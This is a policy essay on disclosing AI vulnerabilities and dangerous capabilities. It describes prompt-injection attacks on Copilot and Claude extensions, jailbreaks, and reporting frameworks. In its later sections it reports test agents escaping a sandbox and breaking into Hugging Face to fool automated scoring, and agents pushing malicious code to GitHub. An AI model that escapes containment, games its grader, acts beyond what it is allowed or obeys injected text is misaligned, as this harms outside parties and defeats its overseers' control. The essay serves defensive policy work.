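This was coordinated disclosure without a strict deadline, and it seems to have worked. Under a fixed 90-day rule, Aim would have published around April, before Microsoft had finished its fix. Customers could then have restricted Copilot, but attackers would have learned a method that required only sending an email.

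Waiting was risky too. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes the flaw as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, so someone else could well have found it during those five months. Microsoft's assurance is more credible than one from a vendor whose software runs elsewhere, because Microsoft could search its own records for attacks, but outsiders can't check it.

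The five months also show that hosting an agent doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Microsoft could deliver a fix to every customer immediately, but it first had to work out how to stop the leak without making Copilot much less useful.

### A flaw that Anthropic declined to fix

On 9 February 2026 the browser-security company LayerX publicly disclosed a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, which connect Anthropic's Claude to programs and data on a user's computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* describes how an attack works. A user with the right extensions asks Claude to check her calendar and deal with what it finds. If an attacker has put instructions in a calendar event, Claude may carry them out by running code with full access to her computer. LayerX said the flaw affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users.

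Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks the company designs its product to resist. It argued that users choose which extensions to install and what those extensions may do. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has allowed the tools to run without asking permission.

This argument is reasonable for someone who knowingly installs a dangerous program, but letting Claude run code isn't the same as letting anyone who can add a calendar event run code. A user might consider each extension carefully and still not notice that two are dangerous together. LayerX researcher Roy Paz wants AI companies to spell out who is responsible for each part of a tool's security. That would help, though users would still need to understand the risk they had accepted.

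Anthropic could have made Claude ask for approval before calendar text led it to run code. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* says vendors often resist fixes that restrict a model's autonomy or require redesigning how its tools trust one another. LayerX sells security products and chose the maximum severity score of 10 itself, so its view of the urgency isn't neutral either.

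Once a vendor has firmly refused to fix a flaw, keeping it private for longer won't produce a patch. Publishing it at least lets users disconnect the affected extensions. To do that, they need to know which combination of extensions is dangerous, but not the exact text an attacker would use.

### Johann Rehberger's month of AI bugs

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of posts about flaws in AI agents, mostly coding agents. *Wrap Up*, on his blog Embrace The Red, lists 29 posts covering products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, GitHub and several smaller companies.

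Rehberger had reported the flaws to the vendors first. In Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he says that many vendors fixed them quickly, some within days, while others ignored him for months and a few stopped replying. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* reports, for example, that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, acknowledged his 6 April report within days but then left his questions unanswered for more than 120 days.

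Windsurf's makers also acknowledged a report and then stopped responding. According to Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, Rehberger published that flaw but withheld the text of the attack because it still worked. This seems a good compromise, although a skilled reader could probably write a similar attack.

On 7 October, Amazon addressed some of his findings in an AWS security bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). The company says it is aware of his posts and that the attacks need an open chat session and access to a malicious file.

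Willison read the posts as they appeared and found an "alarming number" of flaws that vendors hadn't fixed within 90 or 120 days. Most of the fixes would have made the tool much less useful. This supports the view that vendors often leave agent flaws open to keep their tools useful, even when a fix is technically possible.

Rehberger's series shows that vendors handled similar problems very differently. He chose which products to test and which findings to publish, so the series can't establish how quickly a typical vendor responds. Other researchers had similar trouble, sometimes with the same vendors.

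| Product and finder | When the vendor heard | What it did | When the finder published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, Aim | January 2025 | Fixed it in May | 11 June 2025 |
| Devin, Rehberger | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged it, then didn't answer | August 2025 |
| Windsurf, Rehberger | 30 May 2025 | Acknowledged it, then didn't answer | August 2025 |
| Cursor, AimLabs | 7 July 2025 | Patched it the next day | After the patch |
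| Windsurf, Tenable | By 5 September 2025 | No fix agreed by 9 October | October 2025 |
| Cursor, Mindgard | 15 December 2025 | No fix by publication | 14 July 2026 |
| Claude Desktop Extensions, LayerX | Before 9 February 2026 | Declined to fix it | 9 February 2026 |

Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI products, found that Cursor on Windows would run a program planted in a project folder. The flaw did not involve prompt injection. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a long series of unanswered messages. The bounty platform HackerOne closed the report as out of scope, reopened it after reproducing the flaw, and passed it to Cursor. Mindgard waited nearly six more months before publishing everything, along with advice on how to block the attack.

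Cursor had taken only a day to patch the flaw that AimLabs reported, so it was able to respond quickly. Programmers also know how to fix the kind of flaw that Mindgard reported. Not every delay occurs because a flaw is impossible to fix, and a vendor that ignores a simple bug for seven months needs a deadline as much as any traditional software company.

### What AI vendors agree to hear about

Some vendors have no way to receive a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. The researchers searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard file where websites list security contacts, and found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 of the 264 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

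Developers of AI models did better, with 8% lacking a reporting channel and 48% mentioning AI. The lack of policies at smaller companies that build on those models matters because these companies are often the only ones able to restrict an agent's permissions.

A disclosure policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but the company had patched prompt injections. Piao and colleagues also couldn't see the rules of private bounty programmes. Their 18% is therefore the share of vendors that publicly tell researchers what to expect, and the share that accept reports may be higher.

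Among policies that address particular AI flaws, 10 of the 14 that mention prompt injection (71%) accept reports of it, but only 3 of the 11 that mention jailbreaks (27%) do. These samples are so small that one vendor changing its policy on jailbreaks would move that figure by nine percentage points.

Vendors were much more willing to accept flaws described by their consequences. In their policies, 91% of mentions of problems such as unauthorised access to data were favourable. A finder who can read another customer's mail should therefore say so at the top of the report, because a vendor that might dismiss "prompt injection" is unlikely to dismiss a data leak.

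Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws:

- Eight said the flaws had too little demonstrable impact.
- Seven said the model was behaving as expected.
- Five said nobody could reproduce the problem reliably.
- Four considered the risk low.
- Two said they couldn't patch it.

Google also argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a good reason to ignore a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but not one that produces instructions for a weapon, because the weapon's victims would be other people.

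Vendors have trouble reproducing AI flaws, but they could ask finders for a success rate. A finder might report that an attack worked in 7 of 20 attempts, and the vendor could run the same test before and after a fix.

If a flaw has no patch, that is a stronger reason not to pay for every report than to refuse reports altogether. If a vendor paid for each jailbreak, people could keep selling it new wordings of the same attack. Eight of the vendors accept unpaid reports through a separate channel, including OpenAI, which says that model issues can't "be fixed directly" one at a time.

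A separate reporting channel has to reach someone who will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting buttons in Google's AI product, which let them flag a bad answer but not describe the method behind it. They received no acknowledgement. They suggest that some companies may not respond because documenting a risk could create evidence for a later lawsuit against them, but they don't have evidence that this explains any particular case.

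### Flaws that affect several vendors

The same attack often works on more than one company's agent, because the agents have similar designs and their models were trained on similar data. ThreatCluster describes attacks that could steal credentials through three agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies paid the researchers, in amounts from $100 to $1,337. None published a security advisory or requested a CVE entry, so customers and other vendors with similar agents were unlikely to hear about the problem from the companies.

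An agent's vendor may also depend on a model that another company controls. Piao and colleagues recommend that the vendor either forward reports to that company or tell researchers which model it uses and where to report flaws in it. Otherwise, a report might never reach the company that can retrain the model.

For the FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found five problems:

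- Researchers often didn't know which channels existed.
- Each system accepted different kinds of flaw and classified them differently.
- The forms asked for different information, with between 7 and 53 fields, and often missed what engineers needed.
- Recipients rarely passed reports to other affected companies.
- Few forms warned people about material that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse images.

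Only two of the 12 forms asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to. This is surprising, since a company would want to deal with those reports first.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool for sending one report to many recipients. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool doesn't accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the reporter's answers determine which further questions appear. A report has up to 30 fields, six of them required.

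The reporter can then download the finished report or send it to chosen AI developers, government agencies, coordinators and public databases. If the report names a particular model, the tool suggests which organisations to notify. Reports use a standard machine-readable format, so recipients can sort them automatically.

FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default, which makes it a less attractive target for someone looking for unfixed flaws. But it can't make a company read a report or fix the flaw. Its creators tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report flaws they had already found. The creators haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

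Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would check who is submitting a jailbreak and grade its severity against a shared standard. It would warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give them a limited period to respond. After that, it would pay the finder, help the finder publish, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

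The proposal is modeled on CERT/CC and would solve the problem of a researcher who has a jailbreak for several models but a contact at only one company. It would also produce data on how quickly AI vendors respond, which current evidence lacks.

The main danger is that the clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks. Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each of six companies had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by sending a description first, then sending the full prompt only to companies whose models are vulnerable.

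Companies could share jailbreaks without creating a new organisation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind exchange such information. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to competitors, though private exchanges would be hard for outsiders to see. Publishing the number of reports shared each year would help show whether developers share them, without revealing any attacks.

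### Severity grading after the withdrawal of Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 showed why companies and governments need a common way to judge jailbreaks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. It gave Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check everyone's nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

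People disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, who saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, wrote during the suspension that the severity was still disputed, and that the government had acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

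Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that those results gave attackers little new ability. It doesn't show what else the same technique might have gotten the model to do, and Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its model back on the market. Independent testing to answer both questions would have been more useful to the government than a list of the vulnerabilities that Amazon happened to find.

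Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It uses four measures:

- Capability gain: how much further the jailbreak takes an attacker than existing tools do.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
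- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The combined score gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other measures. Assessors can raise the final level, for example when nobody can block the jailbreak soon, but they can't lower it.

The capability measure depends on what attackers can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. A jailbreak that helped a model be the first to discover Log4Shell would have been serious. The same result would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

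By this measure, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score at or near zero if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale could have shown the government that the company was at least using a consistent standard. But it couldn't have settled the dispute by itself, because the two sides would still have needed to agree on the evidence for each score.

The draft could also lead assessors to underestimate jailbreaks that affect the whole industry. Suppose one technique unlocks the same dangerous help from five companies' models. Each company might argue that attackers gain little from its model because they can get the same help from the other four. If all five gave the jailbreak a low score, none would treat it as urgent. Assessors should compare what attackers can do with the jailbreak to what they could do if every affected company blocked it.

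Including discoverability in a severity score creates a different problem, because publishing a jailbreak can raise its score. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but a company could use the higher score to blame the researcher. It would be clearer to report the harm a jailbreak makes possible separately from how easily attackers can find it.

### An evaluator's policy for different kinds of flaw

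Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats fixable security problems differently from other bad behaviour in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026. The policy is meant to satisfy AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent evaluations, which requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for the vulnerabilities they find (requirement 5.4).

For a security vulnerability, Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days. It may wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same problem.

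Under Transluce's policy, a flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely accepted as undesirable, would meaningfully help malicious people cause harm soon, and has a specific, feasible fix. Transluce includes severe safeguard failures such as universal jailbreaks. These don't clearly meet the last condition if companies can block known jailbreaks but can't prevent new ones. Transluce seems to count blocking a particular jailbreak as a fix, which is sensible if it tells the public that similar attacks may still work.

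Prompt injection is hard to classify under this definition. Nobody can completely stop a model from obeying text in an email, but a vendor can stop the agent from forwarding mail without permission. Sixty days could be enough time to add that restriction, even though keeping the flaw private for any length of time wouldn't be enough to solve prompt injection itself.

Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers notice of what it calls behavioural flaws, such as flattery, deception or harmful responses to people with mental health problems. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, for example, publishing this could help people avoid it without being of much use to attackers.

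This flexibility makes sense because a fixed delay could leave users exposed to a problem that can harm them without an attacker. But developers can't easily predict when they will get notice, and Transluce decides for itself which category a finding belongs in. Those decisions would be easier to check if Transluce published a short explanation each time it gave no notice.

Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when an open-weight model can't be patched. It may also hold back some attack examples and later test the developer's fix on them, which is a good way to check whether the fix blocks only the reported wording. Developers without a reasonable disclosure policy that offers safe harbour may get no advance notice, which gives them a reason to adopt one. Confidentiality agreements can prevent Transluce from following its normal policy.

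### Whether the EU's reporting duty covers hosted agents

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires some vendors to report flaws to the authorities. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The same applies to severe security incidents (TechInformed, 2026). The duty covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026), although most of the Act's other obligations begin on 11 December 2027.

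The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which clearly include software that people install. Whether it covers hosted agents is less clear. Under Article 3(2), remote software can count as part of a product when the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Sorena AI (2026), a publisher of compliance guidance, calls this a test for manufacturer-controlled remote software.

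The duty would therefore probably cover a desktop email program whose built-in agent runs on the manufacturer's servers, and an AI browser that works the same way. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that customers use only through a website, unless the agent supports another product that the Act covers. If the email program relied on a model run by an unrelated company, the manufacturer would still have duties for its own product, but the other company's servers might not count as part of that product.

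These boundaries were uncertain in March, when the European Commission published draft guidance and Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) listed remote data processing among the grey areas. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission published further guidance on 27 July. That guidance isn't binding, so a vendor with an unusual product may still have to wait for a regulator or court to decide.

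Even when the Act covers an agent, a researcher's report doesn't trigger the 24-hour duty unless there is active exploitation or a severe incident. If Microsoft is right that nobody exploited EchoLeak, the same flaw wouldn't require an early warning today. Because prompt injections are hard to notice, a vendor that doesn't check for them may never learn of an attack it would have to report.

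## Findings of dangerous capability: what to publish and whom to tell

A researcher may find that the email agent's model can break into company networks. The vendor can't patch this capability, so software disclosure norms only partly help the researcher decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail.

### Why a capability is different from a bug

Besides restricting or withdrawing the model, a developer can pause its development or guard its weights against theft, according to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024). These measures all control access to the capability without removing it. Changing the training data comes closer to removing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that someone who downloads such a model may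 be able to restore the ability with further training.

The people who most need to respond often work outside the vendor. If a model helps design toxins, for example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders. A finder who tells only the vendor leaves these companies uninformed.

News of a capability can also be what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, no patch makes such knowledge useless to attackers. The private period for a bug should end when the vendor has a fix, but for a capability it ends when other people have models that can do the same thing, because secrecy is then not much use. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. A network operator who first hears about a capability when a closed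 model comes out may have about half a year before anyone can download a similar model and strip out its safeguards. That estimate comes from hacking tests, and the gap in biology could be quite different.

### Four things a finder can publish

The levels of detail that suit a software flaw need some adjusting for a capability. A finder can publish any of the following:

- Existence: the model can break into a company network.
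- Measurement: what the test was, how many attempts the model made and how often it succeeded.
- Elicitation: the prompts, tools, computing budget and disabled safeguards that drew the ability out.
- Output: what the model produced, such as a working attack.

An April 2026 evaluation shows how much the first two can convey. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Disclose.io, reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 a few weeks earlier.

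Both models can complete the attack, but most of their attempts failed. They differed by a single run, which is no evidence that either is better. Without these results, readers might assume that the models succeed reliably, and publishing them would not help a criminal much. AISI's testers also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. Customers and governments can learn a good deal about the safeguards from how long this took, without seeing the jailbreak.

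Elicitation is harder to deal with, because a result can depend on it as much as on the model. UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability. Encouragement can matter too. In the work behind Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude at first refused to look for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, because it considered the problem hopeless. It made progress after a researcher wrote that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". A tester who had stopped at the refusal would have reported that the model lacked the ability.

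A company's statement that its model can't do something dangerous is worth little unless readers know how hard the company tried to get the model to do it. Publishing the elicitation methods behind a negative result is usually fairly safe, since they didn't produce anything dangerous, though in biology the test questions themselves may be sensitive. When a test does find a dangerous capability, the finder can give the prompts and tools to a second evaluator and tell the public only roughly how much effort the test took. Transluce's policy of withholding details that would mainly help attackers allows for this.

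An agent's output is the most dangerous part of a finding to publish and sometimes the most convincing evidence for it. If an agent produces a working attack on a cipher, for example, anyone with a large enough computer can run it and see whether it recovers the key.

### Who heard first in five cases

| Case | Who heard before the public | How long they had | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|
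| GPT-2, 2019 | No private period for defenders | None | The largest model, for nine months |
| AI-designed proteins, 2025 | Makers of screening software, governments | Long enough to improve the software | Sensitive data and code, open to vetted applicants |
| HAWK signatures, 2026 | Its designers, the US government, industry partners | Four to eight weeks for the designers | Details of other, unfinished attacks |
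| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face, which had detected the attack itself | A day after OpenAI identified its agents | The prompt, most of the agents' raw reasoning, some figures |
| UK AISI's test, 2026 | GitHub, where the worst conduct took place | About a week | The targeted project's name, in AISI's summary |

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is the oldest case, though the model would not be considered dangerous today. In February 2019 the company published a paper about the model, which wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it was worried about fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two graduate students at Brown University had already released their own copy, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing. They could do this because OpenAI had published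 the model's test results and enough of the method for others to repeat it, so withholding the full model kept the capability from the public for about six months instead of nine.

OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. One would expect this whether the delay had worked or the model had never been very dangerous. Outside universities used the time to study how convincing the model's text was and how to detect it, but nobody needed the nine months to finish a defence.

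In the case of AI-designed proteins, defenders had screening software to fix. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to check whether a customer is asking for something hazardous, mainly by comparing the order with known sequences. In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that the software often missed them. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

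The researchers told the software's makers and government bodies privately, and helped the makers improve the software. After the update, it caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. The researchers then published the problem, the measurements and a general account of the method. A biosecurity organisation, IBBIS, holds the sensitive data and code in tiers and vets the people who ask for them.

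Nobody had patched the design tools, so they remained as capable as before. Coordinated disclosure worked because a few companies could strengthen the defence and the researchers knew who they were. It may protect less in future. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological AI tools. If an agent can rebuild a tool from a published description, restricting access to the code achieves less, and authors will need to describe their methods more carefully.

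Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, combined an ordinary vulnerability report with a capability finding. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who wasn't an expert in that kind of cryptography, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

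Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the full method and demonstration code, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code attacks only the smallest version and takes under four hours on a 96-core server. Publishing everything was reasonable because nobody had deployed HAWK and the purpose of the standards competition is to find such weaknesses. Leiden University researchers helped design HAWK, and the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presents the finding as a sign of both AI's promise and the difficulty of building lasting security.

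The capability finding concerns far more people than HAWK's designers, since a model that can do this to one scheme may do it to others. Anthropic reported early results against several other ciphers but held back the details until it had studied them further. It also asked what researchers should do if a model breaks a system that people already rely on. The HAWK timetable would be a poor precedent for such a case. Replacing a cipher can take years, as NXP's customers found with their fare cards, and criminals could use demonstration code throughout that time.

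### Two incidents during testing

The two remaining cases concern things that agents actually did to outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards reduced. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

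OpenAI acted quickly once it knew about the attack. But it took a week to notice, even though it was the company best placed to explain the attack, and a disclosure rule can't make a company report something it hasn't detected.

OpenAI (2026) also had a conventional vulnerability to report, because the agents had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. OpenAI told the vendor privately. Its first public statement described the software without naming it, and an update a week later gave the name. OpenAI also contacted the owners of other services where agents had used exposed credentials. Treating these as separate findings let OpenAI tell each affected company about its own problem.

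OpenAI then invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026):

- OpenAI set the dates in scope, and the investigators answered seven specific questions.
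- OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, and an earlier and a later episode were out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but not the description of the scope and terms.
- METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30 such quotations, and METR paraphrased others. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions. This assurance is useful because readers can't otherwise tell whether a deletion was important.

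The more serious limit on METR's independence may be its need for future invitations. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this worry affected its judgment calls on drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't have to weigh what it publishes against the risk of losing access.

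Even so, the investigation corrected the public account. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. METR found that they could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could fool it. The test's designers therefore couldn't have removed the main reason for the attack by guarding the answers more closely.

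AISI had its own incident in the same month, when some agents in a hacking exercise took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The exercise had internet access on and the developers' filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the test within about an hour. Agents had tried to get malicious code accepted into a real project on GitHub. Before publishing in early August, AISI told GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify users. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

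AISI published its explanation later, on 23 October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic, which developed the model responsible for most of the conduct, released a separate analysis the same day, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the technical results. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

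Publishing in two stages seems right for an incident. The people affected needed to hear about it within days, and other testers needed to know quickly that open internet access was risky. If AISI had rushed out an explanation in August, it would probably have been wrong or incomplete.

### What publicity achieves and what it risks

Publicity helps people prepare only if they learn something they can act on. After its incident, AISI advised organisations to keep up ordinary security practices and to be careful with code from strangers, which was already good advice before the incident. The makers of the DNA-screening software received a set of examples that their products had missed, which was much more useful. Anyone warning defenders should tell them what to change, and that often requires more detail than the public gets.

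There is better evidence that publicity makes companies and public bodies answer for their mistakes. OpenAI admitted that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. AISI admitted that it hadn't reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had set up some runs so that the task appeared impossible within its intended scope. Other organisations can use these admissions to check their own tests. Anthropic has reported four incidents from evaluations that were connected to the internet by mistake. It searched its records and found no others of similar or worse severity.

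Outside testing also helps protect the public from exaggeration. A company benefits from seeming to have a model too powerful to release, and OpenAI was suspected of this with GPT-2 in 2019. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype* describes AISI's evaluation as partial independent confirmation. AISI found continued improvement on individual challenges and a significant improvement on long, multi-step attacks, which is more informative than a claim that the model is too dangerous to release or that the restriction is just marketing.

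A finder can also exaggerate a danger by choosing the wrong numbers. Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (8%), including 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) but only 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The overall rate therefore understates the problem for Mythos 5 and overstates it for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the filters. A finder should publish the number of runs and the conditions along with the frightening example.

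The risk of misuse comes mainly from publishing the elicitation method and the model's output. Knowing that a model succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts does not enable anyone to break into a company. Attackers may still learn which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking, which is a real risk when its safeguards are weak. In that case, the finder could report the result to the developer first and wait for better safeguards before publishing, as with a jailbreak.

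Imitation is harder to prevent. Every well-funded group could learn from Anthropic's announcement that $100,000 and some persistence can produce new attacks on cryptography. A hostile government might well have tried anyway, but the news would raise its estimate of the chance of success. This risk is greatest when a capability is surprising and few people are looking for it. Once a second developer's model has the same ability, secrecy achieves little. GPT-5.5 closely matched Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated attack within weeks, so keeping the first result secret would have delayed imitators very little.

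### Duties to tell governments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has separate rules for incidents and risk assessments. A developer of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, but the office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

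Discovering a dangerous capability isn't itself an incident under this law. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The attack on Hugging Face might fall under this fourth kind, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. But a company that wanted to stay silent could dispute nearly every part of the definition.

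The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for more information earlier. It is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies whose models pose "systemic risk" report to the EU's AI Office before release on the model's risks, their safeguards and any external evaluations. They also report serious incidents by short deadlines, such as two days when critical infrastructure is affected. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act since August 2026.

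The code also protects outside finders. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, handle sensitive data responsibly and follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy must allow publication within 30 business days unless a higher systemic risk justifies a longer delay. The exception makes sense, but it probably covers many of the most important findings, and the summary gives no maximum delay. Companies also may not train their models on an evaluator's tests without explicit consent, so an evaluator who hopes the company will train the model to refuse requests like those in the tests should give that consent in the report.

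In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the federal government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, after the government had used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

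Some of that secrecy may be justified, since a list of the government's hacking tests could help a developer prepare its model to pass them. But that concern doesn't justify hiding which agency receives a finding, what the agency may do with it, or whether the agency warns the people at risk. Without those facts, outside researchers can't tell whether the government already knows about a capability, and hospitals and power companies can't tell whether anyone would warn them.

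### A coordinator for capability reports

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to settle those questions in advance. They interviewed 66 experts and proposed a process with three roles, modelled loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Finders, who may be developers, hired evaluators, independent researchers or government testers, report evidence of a dangerous capability. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, checks which reports are serious and passes them to defenders, who act on them. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and businesses such as DNA manufacturers.

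In one of their examples, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US agency for cyber defence. The government and the company can then use the same capability to find and repair the weaknesses before the model is released. This is the main advantage over an announcement, since a power company that hears only that models are getting better at hacking still doesn't know where its own systems are weak.

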